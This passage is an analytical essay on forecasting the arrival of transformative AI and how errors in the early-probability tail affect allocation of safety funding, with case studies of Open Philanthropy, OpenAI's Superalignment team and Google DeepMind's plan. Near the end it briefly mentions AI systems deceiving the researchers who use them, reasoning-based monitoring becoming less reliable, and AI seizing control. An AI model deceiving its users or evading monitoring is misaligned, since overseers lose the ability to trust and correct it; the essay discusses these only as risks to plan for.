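Han and Budescu give the example of a 2001 forecast of euro-area inflation with nine bins. Recalibration lowered the total probability of the five lowest bins from 65% to 40%, which improved the forecast because inflation turned out to be in the sixth bin. But they had chosen the recalibration parameter, γ = 0.62, because it gave the best score for that known outcome. For another forecaster predicting the same figure, the best γ was 3.91, which made the forecast more extreme instead of less, so a single outcome can't show which correction is right.

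Analysts normally estimate γ from many past questions, and the estimate depends on which questions they use. In the geopolitical tournament, the best γ for combined forecasts was generally above 1, because combining many people's probabilities had left the result too close to 50%. Applying a γ of 2 to an arrival forecast would cut a 5% chance within five years to 0.3%. Clemen and Lichtendahl's *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (2002) proposes a Bayesian model for correcting narrow intervals, but any such model needs evidence of how large the errors are. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to calibrate on.

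Proxy milestones could fill the gap, but different milestones imply corrections in opposite directions. The AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament would have moved the superforecasters' dates earlier, while the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture would have moved them later. A stated probability of zero stays at zero whatever the value of γ.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

In Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, analysts test experts before combining their forecasts. The model has been used for volcanic eruptions, ice sheets and food-borne disease. Each expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point for questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert answering twenty questions, about one answer should fall below the 5% point, nine between the 5% point and the median, nine between the median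 and the 95% point, and one above the 95% point.

An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. The model multiplies this by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions, and gives more weight to experts with higher products.

This test can detect location errors as well as narrow intervals. If an expert's dates are consistently too late, most of the true values will fall before the expert's medians, and the expert's forecasts will receive less weight. The correction carries over to the forecast of interest only if the expert makes the same error in that forecast.

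Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that less than a third of individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. But some experts really are better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, shuffled the answers within each panel and found that luck almost certainly could not produce such large differences between experts.

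They also compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 studies because they produced more informative forecasts. Their average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights; perfect calibration would give an average of 0.5. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found the same trade-off in an earlier set of 33 studies. A method that scores higher mainly by narrowing the combined forecast could leave too little probability in the early tail.

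AI milestones are also awkward test questions because many of them depend on the overall pace of progress. If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of 1.8 independent errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions. Such a correction would stop the model from penalizing an expert ten times for one mistake, but it would also leave less evidence for telling experts apart.

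### Combining several people's probabilities

Even without weights, the choice of rule for combining forecasts can change a small probability severalfold. Suppose five experts put the chance of an early arrival at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical expert gives a different answer.

| Most sceptical answer | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
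| 0.1% | 2% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 2% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 2% | 8.6% | 0 |

To get the last column, an analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This rule gives a lot of influence to people who state extreme probabilities. In the example, the result depends heavily on whether the sceptic said 0.1% or 0.001%, a distinction that few people can make reliably. If anyone says zero, the result is zero regardless of the other four opinions. Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, but their choice of number then affects the result.

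The mean has the opposite weakness. The sceptic's answer barely changes it, but the 30% answer raises it a lot, and without that answer it would be 3.3%. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, but it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. When AI researchers estimated the chance that every occupation would be automated within ten years, the median was zero and the mean was 6%. The geometric mean of odds would also have been zero.

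The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory and a planner thinks the five theories are equally likely to be right, the mean is correct by the rules of probability. If they have the same information and their answers differ through random error, averaging on the odds scale can cancel the errors better. Han and Budescu cite a study of the geopolitical tournament in which recalibrating each person's forecast and then averaging on the odds scale improved accuracy most. Experts on AI timelines disagree largely about theory, which favours the mean for early arrival, though a panel would still need protection from a careless or attention-seeking member.

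Averaging dates instead of probabilities can remove the early tail. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely. Similarly, if one AI expert's 90% interval runs from 2 to 6 years and another's from 30 to 70, the averaged interval runs from 16 to 38. Averaging their probabilities instead gives at least a 47% chance of arrival within six years, because the first expert considers that 95% likely.

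Averaging people's probabilities can reduce overprecision, because people who are each too sure of different dates can together produce a suitably wide forecast. This is probably why equally weighted averages did so well on statistical accuracy in Cooke's studies even though most individuals did badly. Averaging can't correct an error the whole group shares.

### Why small probabilities are unstable

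People tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then to assign it too high a probability. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, call this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking about the probability changes it.

In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that lists the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have moved all of those causes' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A forecaster who lists the routes to transformative AI may similarly leave too little probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

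Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. Someone might therefore give transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within five years, but give 1% to each of five separate ways it could happen, for a total of 5%. These answers contradict each other, and they don't show which is closer to the truth.

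Coherence checks can expose contradictions between a forecaster's probabilities. Karger and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years. An organiser can ask about the whole period and about its parts, show the forecaster any mismatch and let them decide what to change. This should make the early tail more consistent, though the forecaster may resolve the mismatch in the wrong direction.

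Other proposals are meant to make small probabilities easier to think about. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris suggest asking whether an event is more or less likely than something with a known probability, such as being struck by lightning. A commenter on their post suggested that forecasters first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it. Karger and colleagues prefer to have people name the values at which the probability falls to 1% or 0.1%. For AI, forecasters would give the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 1%, so nobody could answer zero. But this is a fixed-probability question, the format that produced more overprecision in earlier experiments.

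### Scores that barely notice the error

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which gives people little reason to distinguish one small probability from another. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, so the penalty for the mistake is (p − q)². Saying 1% when the truth is 10% adds only 0.09², or 0.0081. Saying 60% when the truth is 51% adds the same amount, although the first mistake understates a risk tenfold and the second hardly matters.

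Forecasters who give probabilities that are too low can still outscore well-calibrated ones over a small set of questions. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens, and in that case someone who said 1% for each scores better than someone who said 10%.

Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, giving 1% to an event whose true probability is 10% lowers the expected score by 0.144, about nine times as much as giving 60% when the true probability is 51%. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Organisers who find this too harsh can forbid answers below some minimum, but forecasters who think the chance is smaller then cannot say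 so.

Some researchers would go further and penalize forecasters more for underestimating the probability of a catastrophe than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would reward exaggeration. They prefer to collect honest probabilities and let policymakers decide how cautious to be. Under either score, forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. A better score therefore gives them a stronger reason to think carefully about small probabilities, but it can't give them knowledge they lack.

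### AI systems as forecasters

Language models don't tire, so an organiser can ask them thousands of questions and repeat the same question in many forms to check for consistency. By 2024 they were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on ordinary forecasting questions, according to research cited in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). But they may have their own problems forecasting scientific progress.

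*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Asked when each advance would appear, all six models gave dates that were too late on average, from 5 months late for Llama 3.3 to 36 months late for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing which method would lead to an advance, with 79% correct, but its dates were still more than nine months late on average. In one case, it predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025.

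This apparent location error may come partly from the choice of advances, because the date test included only those that had happened by March 2026 and left out any that came later or never. Suppose, for illustration, that many possible advances each have a 10% chance of happening in any year. The correct median wait is about six and a half years, so a researcher who tests only the advances that happened within two years will find a perfect forecaster about five and a half years late. The models also gave single dates, so their answers don't show how much probability they would have put on earlier dates.

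Wu and colleagues also asked models yes-or-no questions about whether advances would happen by a given date, some with altered claims, and the models did about as well as chance. Giving them more scientific literature from before their training ended improved their forecasts but did not remove the problem. Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

Asking many AI systems widens a forecast less than asking many people with different theories. Copies of one model share its training, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If most forecasts in that text put transformative AI decades away, the models' answers could agree closely and all be too late.

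## How a misjudged early tail changes the best allocation of safety work

The probability a planner gives to early arrival affects when to start measures that take years to prepare. It also affects how to divide money and people between work that helps if transformative AI comes soon and work that helps if it comes later. In a simple model of this division, using 5% when the evidence warrants 10% does little harm, while planning on a probability near zero can waste much of a budget. How much it wastes depends on how quickly extra spending stops helping. Planners can also lose a lot by giving early arrival too much weight.

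### Lead time

A safety measure's lead time, L, is the number of years between deciding on it and having it work. The measure comes too late if transformative AI arrives within L years, which has probability F(L), where F is the cumulative distribution of arrival times. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so he values the book at 80% of what it would be worth if it were sure to come in time.

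By this reasoning, the early tail hardly affects whether a slow project is worth doing. Someone who sees a 5% chance of transformative AI arriving within five years would value the book at 95% of its full value, and someone who sees a 0.4% chance would value it at 99.6%. The tail matters much more to the choice between starting now and waiting. If work on a measure that takes five years starts five years from now, it will finish too late if transformative AI arrives in less than ten years.

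Under the warranted forecast used earlier, waiting therefore raises the risk of being too late from 5% to 19%. The forecaster whose range is too narrow thinks waiting adds only about 8 percentage points, and the one whose dates are too late thinks it adds less than 3. These two forecasters agree about the next five years but would disagree about how urgent it is to begin.

Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to resolve until events are upon us, when only blunt responses will be left. This is a good reason not to delay slow measures until there is a clear warning. With six months' warning, a government could still pass a rule that takes three months, but it couldn't train inspectors if that takes five years.

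*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who learns the arrival date shortly beforehand. When the funder had six months' warning and spent 10% of its money in that time, the paper's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, it rose by 56%. These gains depend on guesses about how much last-minute research can achieve, and the funder would need a plan for spending the money quickly.

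### Dividing a budget between early and late arrival

Consider a planner who splits a budget between work that pays off only if arrival is early and work that pays off only if it is late. Let p be the warranted chance of early arrival and x the share of the budget spent on early work. Assume that success matters equally in both cases and that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Apart from a constant, the expected benefit is

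p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

If p is the probability of early arrival and x is the share of the budget spent preparing for it, an extra dollar does good in proportion to p/x on the early side and (1 − p)/(1 − x) on the late side. At the best split these are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one side to the other would do more good. They are equal when x = p, so a planner who sees a 10% chance of early arrival should spend 10% of the budget preparing for it.

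If the planner uses a different probability, q, the expected loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a mistaken set of probabilities is from the right one. It is calculated by dividing the share each outcome should have received by the share it did receive, taking the logarithms, and averaging them using the right probabilities. The outcome that received too little counts as a loss and the other as a gain, but the loss is larger unless q equals p. A mistaken forecaster loses the same amount under the logarithmic score described earlier.

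The table shows the loss when the warranted chance is 10%. The last column gives the share of the whole budget that the planner could have thrown away with the same result. (All the calculations with this model are illustrations.)

| Chance planned on | Expected loss | Equivalent share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | All of it |
| 0.1% | 0.367 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.144 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.021 | 2% |
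| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 19% | 0.031 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.368 | 31% |

If the evidence warrants a 10% chance of early arrival, planning on 1% causes almost five times as much loss as planning on 19%, though both are nine points off. If the evidence warrants 1% instead, planning on 10% causes a loss of 0.071, about half the loss from planning on 1% when 10% is warranted. Large overestimates are also harmful. When 10% is warranted, planning on 50% causes as much loss as planning on 0.1%.

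A gambler dividing money among horses faces a similar problem. John Kelly showed in 1956 that someone who bets all their money on every race does best in the long run by staking on each horse a share equal to its chance of winning. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) restates this result, including that betting other shares reduces the growth rate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the horses' chances and the shares bet. But Kelly's reasoning requires winnings to compound over many races, and transformative AI will arrive at most once. Even for gamblers, the economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth reflects only one attitude to risk, as Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim recount in *A resource theory of gambling* (2025).

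Logarithmic returns to safety work therefore need a different justification. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for them from our ignorance of how hard the problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success.

This justification can't hold for very small budgets, because a logarithm falls without limit, while a chance of success can't fall below zero. The unlimited loss from planning on a zero chance of early arrival is therefore an exaggeration. The loss also becomes finite if anyone else is doing early work. If others spend the equivalent of 2% of the planner's budget on it, a planner who ignores a 10% chance of early arrival loses 0.086.

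Few planners know what probability the evidence warrants. A planner who finds 1% and 10% equally credible should plan on their average, 5.5%, which gives an expected loss of 0.022. Planning on 10% to be safe would raise the expected loss to 0.036, and planning on 1% would raise it to 0.072. The larger loss from underestimating is a reason to average across the credible views instead of choosing the most likely one, but not to plan on a probability above that average.

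A planner can't discover the error by checking the plan against their own beliefs. Someone who puts the early tail at 1% will calculate that moving to the 10% plan would lose 0.071, even if it would actually gain 0.144. In *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*, Sharma (2026) proved more generally that an investor's mistaken portfolio always appears to outperform the best one when judged by the beliefs that would justify it.

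### Returns, stakes and tractability

The best split of safety work changes if returns aren't logarithmic. Bleuler and colleagues derive the best bets for gamblers who value extra winnings in different ways. Applied to safety work, their formula gives each scenario a share proportional to its probability raised to some power. The power is above 1 if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns, and below 1 if they diminish faster. The table assumes a warranted chance of 10% and expresses each cost as an equivalent share of the budget.

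| How returns diminish | Best share for early work | Cost of planning on 1% | Cost of planning on 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (benefit grows with the square root of spending) | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Logarithmically | 10% | 13% | 3.0% |
| Quickly (remaining harm is proportional to 1/spending) | 25% | 23% | 2.6% |

With slowly diminishing returns, both mistakes do little harm, and the overestimate is slightly worse. Even planning on a probability of zero wastes only 1.2% of the budget. If returns don't diminish at all, the planner should put everything into the likelier scenario, so an error about a small probability does no harm. At the other extreme, a planner who cares only about the worst case should split the budget equally, whatever the forecast is. Underestimates are therefore the worse error only if returns diminish fairly quickly.

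There is little evidence about how quickly the returns to safety research spending diminish. Cook and Corlouer guessed, with a wide margin of error, that doubling a year's spending would produce 1.23 times as much new research. If that is right and the chance of success rises in proportion to the amount of research, a 10% chance of early arrival would justify spending about 4% of the budget on preparing for it.

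They assumed, however, that success follows an S-shaped curve, on which the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot and the last ones achieve little again. A small hedge may therefore do almost nothing. If early work needs a fifth of the budget to get started, spending a tenth on it could be worse than spending nothing or a fifth.

If success after an early arrival matters three times as much as success after a later one, or responds three times as strongly to extra effort, the best share of safety work for early arrival is 25%, assuming logarithmic returns and a 10% chance of early arrival. The loss from planning as if that chance were 1% rises from 0.144 to 0.41. If early success matters a third as much, the best share is 3.6% and the loss is 0.049.

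Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives rough estimates of such differences for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. The value of preventing AI from seizing control depends partly on how good the future would be afterwards. The paper's two authors estimate that this future would be worth 30% to 50% more with automation by 2035 than with automation by 2027, and 55% to 90% more than with automation by 2045. They think a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power, while a much later one would give authoritarian governments more influence.

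Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point before a 2035 arrival would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points before a 2027 arrival to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

Work on other problems, such as preventing coups, looks most valuable if AI comes after 2035. This is because success on those problems matters only if people also keep control of AI, which is more likely with more time. The authors warn that they might have ranked the work differently on another day.

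If a funder could reduce risk equally well in either case, a penalty of this size for an early arrival would lower its best share in the budget model from 10% to 7% or 8%. That is much smaller than the change between planning on 10% and planning on 1%.

### Work that only present-day people can do

In 2014 Toby Ord considered how to time work on risks to humanity's survival. In Cotton-Barratt's summary, most considerations favour first setting a field's direction and helping it grow, then working directly on the problems later. Cotton-Barratt adds that nobody knows how much time there will be. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years.

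Later spending on the late scenario can justify putting more of today's budget into early arrival than its probability alone suggests. If people in the budget model will later spend four times today's budget on the late scenario, the total is five budgets. A 10% chance of early arrival then justifies spending a tenth of that total on early work, which is half of today's budget because all of it has to be spent now. A planner who put the chance at 1% would spend only 5% of today's budget on early work. The expected loss is still 0.144, but the planner now misallocates 45% of today's budget instead of 9%.

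Cotton-Barratt's own model compares one extra unit of work on AI that arrives within twenty years with one on AI that arrives twenty to seventy years ahead. The value of the early work relative to the late work is the product of three ratios:

- the chance of early arrival divided by the chance of late arrival
- how relevant today's work would be to the early problem, divided by how relevant it would be to the late one
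- the total resources that the late problem will eventually receive, divided by those the early problem will receive

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians makes an extra unit of early work about 3.3 times as valuable as an extra unit of late work, even though the first ratio makes early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. If the researchers had put the first ratio at 0.022, the product would have been 0.33, and late work would have been about three times as valuable as early work. Early and late work are equally valuable when early arrival has about 6% of the total probability for the seventy years.

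The variation in the estimates could also reverse the conclusion. The five answers for the resources ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, that makes early work anywhere from half as valuable to ten times as valuable.

A second model assumes that a field's growth depends on the work already done, so extra work today leads to more work in every later year. Late scenarios have more years to benefit from this, and on the median estimates, work aimed at them is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early scenarios. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Together, the models give fairly good reason not to ignore either scenario, but weaker reason to favour early arrival.

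### Spending now or investing

Funders must also decide how much to spend each year and how much to invest for later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder pays for research and for influence over AI developers to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. If safety is moderately difficult, the funder's best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 30% of its money a year with a median arrival date of 2030, 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050.

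The best plan did about 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year when the median date for AGI was 2030, but only 12% better when it was 2050. Spending too slowly therefore does the most harm if AGI is likely to come soon. However, the comparison moves the median date, so it applies more to forecasts that are too late than to forecasts with a reasonable median and too thin an early tail.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model with much lower optimal spending rates, which peak at 3% a year if the median forecast for AGI is about 2050 and at 5% if it is ten years away. If AGI is very unlikely within the coming decade, the funder should invest everything and spend nothing yet. With a median a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

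The models differ partly because the second places a value on money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. An earlier version of the second model also gave leftover money no value, and it led to a much higher spending rate, sometimes the entire budget.

The advice to spend nothing also depends on the assumption that money buys research instantly and at any scale. Without lead times, a funder loses little by waiting until arrival looks close. But a funder who had spent nothing for decades might find few trained researchers to hire, so a thin early tail is more dangerous in practice than in this model.

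Cook and Corlouer's result has its own weaknesses. Their model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook sometimes spent only five minutes on an estimate. It largely leaves out safety research by people the funder doesn't pay, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. It also assumes that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years. Influence that fades quickly can justify heavy early spending even when the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2050.

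Investing isn't safe either. Their estimate of the wealth available to the wider movement included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies went bankrupt less than a month after the estimate was published.

### The costs of overweighting early arrival

Some of the best projects take many years to produce results. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. He also mentions AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to establish the field about ten years earlier, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone certain that transformative AI was three years away would have had little reason to start either project.

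Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10% to 25% a year. At 15%, resources quadruple in ten years, so each dollar spent now on early arrival means about four fewer for late arrival. If returns are logarithmic, this growth doesn't change the best split between early and late work, because late work gains four times the resources but each further dollar then does a quarter as much good. Bleuler and colleagues likewise note that, in gambling, Kelly's best bets don't depend on the odds.

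Growth strengthens the case for late work if returns diminish slowly. On the square-root assumption, fourfold growth cuts the best early share from 1.2% to 0.3%. If returns diminish quickly, fourfold growth instead raises the best early share from 25% to 40%, because the late scenario will already be well funded.

Ord thinks that a five-to-ten-year project would remain a person's best option about half the time, even after allowing for early arrival. The best option is often several times better than the next, so a one-in-five chance of finishing too late need not change the choice. He urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on early arrival.

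A false alarm can damage later work. Ord worries that a named year will pass without incident and discredit those who mentioned it, especially after so many journalists reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In the budget model, planning for a 10% chance of early arrival instead of 1%, when 10% is warranted, gains 0.144. That gain would disappear if the change also led to a public alarm that made all late work 15% less effective when early arrival did not happen.

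This harm comes mainly from what people claim rather than what they fund. A planner can fund early measures while stating plainly that early arrival has a 10% chance. Fear of embarrassment can also cause the opposite error. Cotton-Barratt points out that if someone prepares for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the chance will probably seem in hindsight to have been far lower, perhaps zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste, so Cotton-Barratt suspects that too few choose it.

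Overestimating the chance of early arrival can also lead people to accept harmful compromises. A political compromise might, for example, raise the chance of a safe outcome by five percentage points if AI arrived early, but lower it by one point if AI arrived late, because it tied the safety movement to politicians who had since lost power. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, the compromise lowers the overall chance of a safe outcome by 0.4 points. Someone who thought the chance of early arrival was 50% would expect the compromise to add two points and would accept it. Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever holds power today.

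Work aimed at the earliest arrivals may be unlikely to succeed. A two-year programme can't help if AI arrives in one year, and a research field may need longer than that to produce anything useful. Cook and Corlouer found some cases, uncommon in their results, where a funder who expected AGI soon should still save for a later arrival. In these cases, success was unlikely at first but a few decades of preparation could improve the odds sharply, the risk of other catastrophes was low, and influence either stayed fairly cheap or didn't matter much.

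If early work is a fifth as tractable as late work, a planner who sees a 10% chance of early arrival can justify spending only about 2% of the budget on early work. A planner who puts the chance at 2% and considers both kinds of work equally tractable would spend about the same. If a promising new measure that takes only a year becomes available, the first planner should spend much more on early work, because its low tractability was the reason for spending so little. The second planner has less reason to, since they still think early arrival is unlikely.

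## What funders, laboratories and governments planned for

Officials seem to have assumed in some government plans that human-level AI was too far off to matter. But the best-documented cases of slow preparation come from organisations that took early arrival seriously. The funder Open Philanthropy and the developer OpenAI both said publicly that very powerful AI might come fairly soon. People at both later said that safety work had received too little support, and they gave reasons other than when they had expected AI to arrive.

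### Two assessments from 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. That October, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within twenty years. The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

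The two estimates may be closer than they look. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, so one person could have accepted both. The council was also discussing machines as capable as people across all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than transformative AI. It noted that some experts expected such machines much sooner, with forecasts ranging from 2030 to centuries away.

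Karnofsky and the committee disagreed more about what to do. Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower-priority one. The committee argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund some research on longer-term ones.

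If the committee was right, a better probability would have changed little. Its argument works well for measures such as securing computer systems, which are useful whenever AI arrives, but not for measures that take years and that only powerful AI would justify, such as training inspectors for AI laboratories. Either way, the committee had two separate reasons for doing little, so a better probability might have left its advice unchanged.

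### Open Philanthropy's spending

Few people were funding AI safety work when Open Philanthropy began. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research and paid for AI policy work and training through separate programmes.

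Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called Karnofsky's 2016 view prescient but judged the $50 million in spending "too slow". Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), wrote that it should have expanded its support for technical work earlier and was now catching up. He attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff, including a failed search for an experienced outsider to lead the programme, and to disappointing results from earlier technical grants.

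Neither reason is that early arrival seemed unlikely. The second is related to timing, though, because Berger added that the organisation had been slow to recognise how AI progress was changing the value of technical research. Researchers can test more predictions about dangerous behaviour on capable models than on weak ones, so waiting for better models was partly sensible. But a funder who waits needs staff and grantees ready to expand when those models appear. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy was trying to allocate at least $40 million within a few months, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

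Karnofsky put the chance at 10% or more within twenty years. As an illustration, a 10% chance over that period would mean only about 5% by 2026 if the chance was the same every year, and less if the yearly chance was rising. A slow build-up in the first few years was consistent with such a low early probability, but it was harder to justify after 2020, when Cotra's model, developed at the same organisation, gave about 8% by 2030.

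Spending also rose for reasons that had little to do with arrival dates. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) attributes an expansion of its work on global catastrophic risks to a "chaotic macro environment" over the previous couple of years. In 2025, Berger said that whether to spend much faster was an open question, and that it depended largely on finding projects that could use the money quickly and well.

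### OpenAI's four-year programme

OpenAI gave a much shorter timescale in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The company set up a team to solve, within four years (by mid-2027), the core technical problems of controlling it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over those four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it at large scale to work on the rest of the problem.

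OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

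The promise was too vague to establish how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. A small allocation in the first year would have been consistent with the last of these. But the refusals held back the team's more ambitious research.

Kahn's sources attributed the team's shortage of computing power to OpenAI's internal politics. Neither they nor Leike said that the company's leaders had come to expect superintelligence later. Most of the sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. But one source said that the shortage had existed from the start. All the sources spoke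 anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a different approach, which gave more weight to testing the models under development than to theories about later ones. Such testing is useful no matter when transformative AI arrives, but it cannot fully replace research on systems that don't exist yet.

OpenAI kept the team's central idea. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company was building an automated AI researcher and would use it to work on alignment. He reported that OpenAI's newest model was much better aligned than the one before it, but that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning was becoming less reliable. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for AI to keep improving this quickly. He judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well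 enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wrote this in September 2026, ten months before the original four-year deadline.

### Plans that allow for early arrival

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* what AI companies would do if the earliest forecasts were right. He expected that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory by 2027. He argued that even people whose median forecast was later should give this more than a 10% chance, which was enough to require a plan. He found the published plans far too thin and asked the companies to release detailed ones for others to criticise.

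Hobbhahn imagined a laboratory that believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow any plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He thought that, at a minimum, the plan had to stop anyone from stealing the laboratory's models and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully deceiving the people using it. He assumed there would be no scientific breakthroughs and no major new laws or treaties.

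A commenter on Hobbhahn's post accepted that governments might not react in time, but pointed out that a plan that assumes this leaves out any work that would make them more likely to act, or to act well. Excessive pessimism about governments may therefore be partly self-fulfilling.

Hobbhahn's first requirement, protecting AI models from theft, was also one of Open Philanthropy's gaps. Two months after Hobbhahn's post, Berger wrote that nobody at the organisation had clearly been in charge of this work in recent years, although it had recognised early that the work mattered. So even a funder that gave early arrival a substantial probability had no dedicated staff for an essential and slow task.

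In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, consisting mainly of measures the company can quickly add to its existing training methods. They accept that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt they would be ready in time.

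This is the clearest case of an early tail changing a plan, because Shah and colleagues state both the assumption and what follows from it. The choice would have a downside if AI arrived late, since slower theoretical work might by then have produced something better. They also expect that automated research could leave very little time to react to new problems, in which case AI systems might have to do more of the safety work.

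The plan covers what a developer can do quickly. It leaves out harms that arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact, partly because preventing them often requires new norms or institutions. These usually take the longest to build, and building them is mostly a job for governments.

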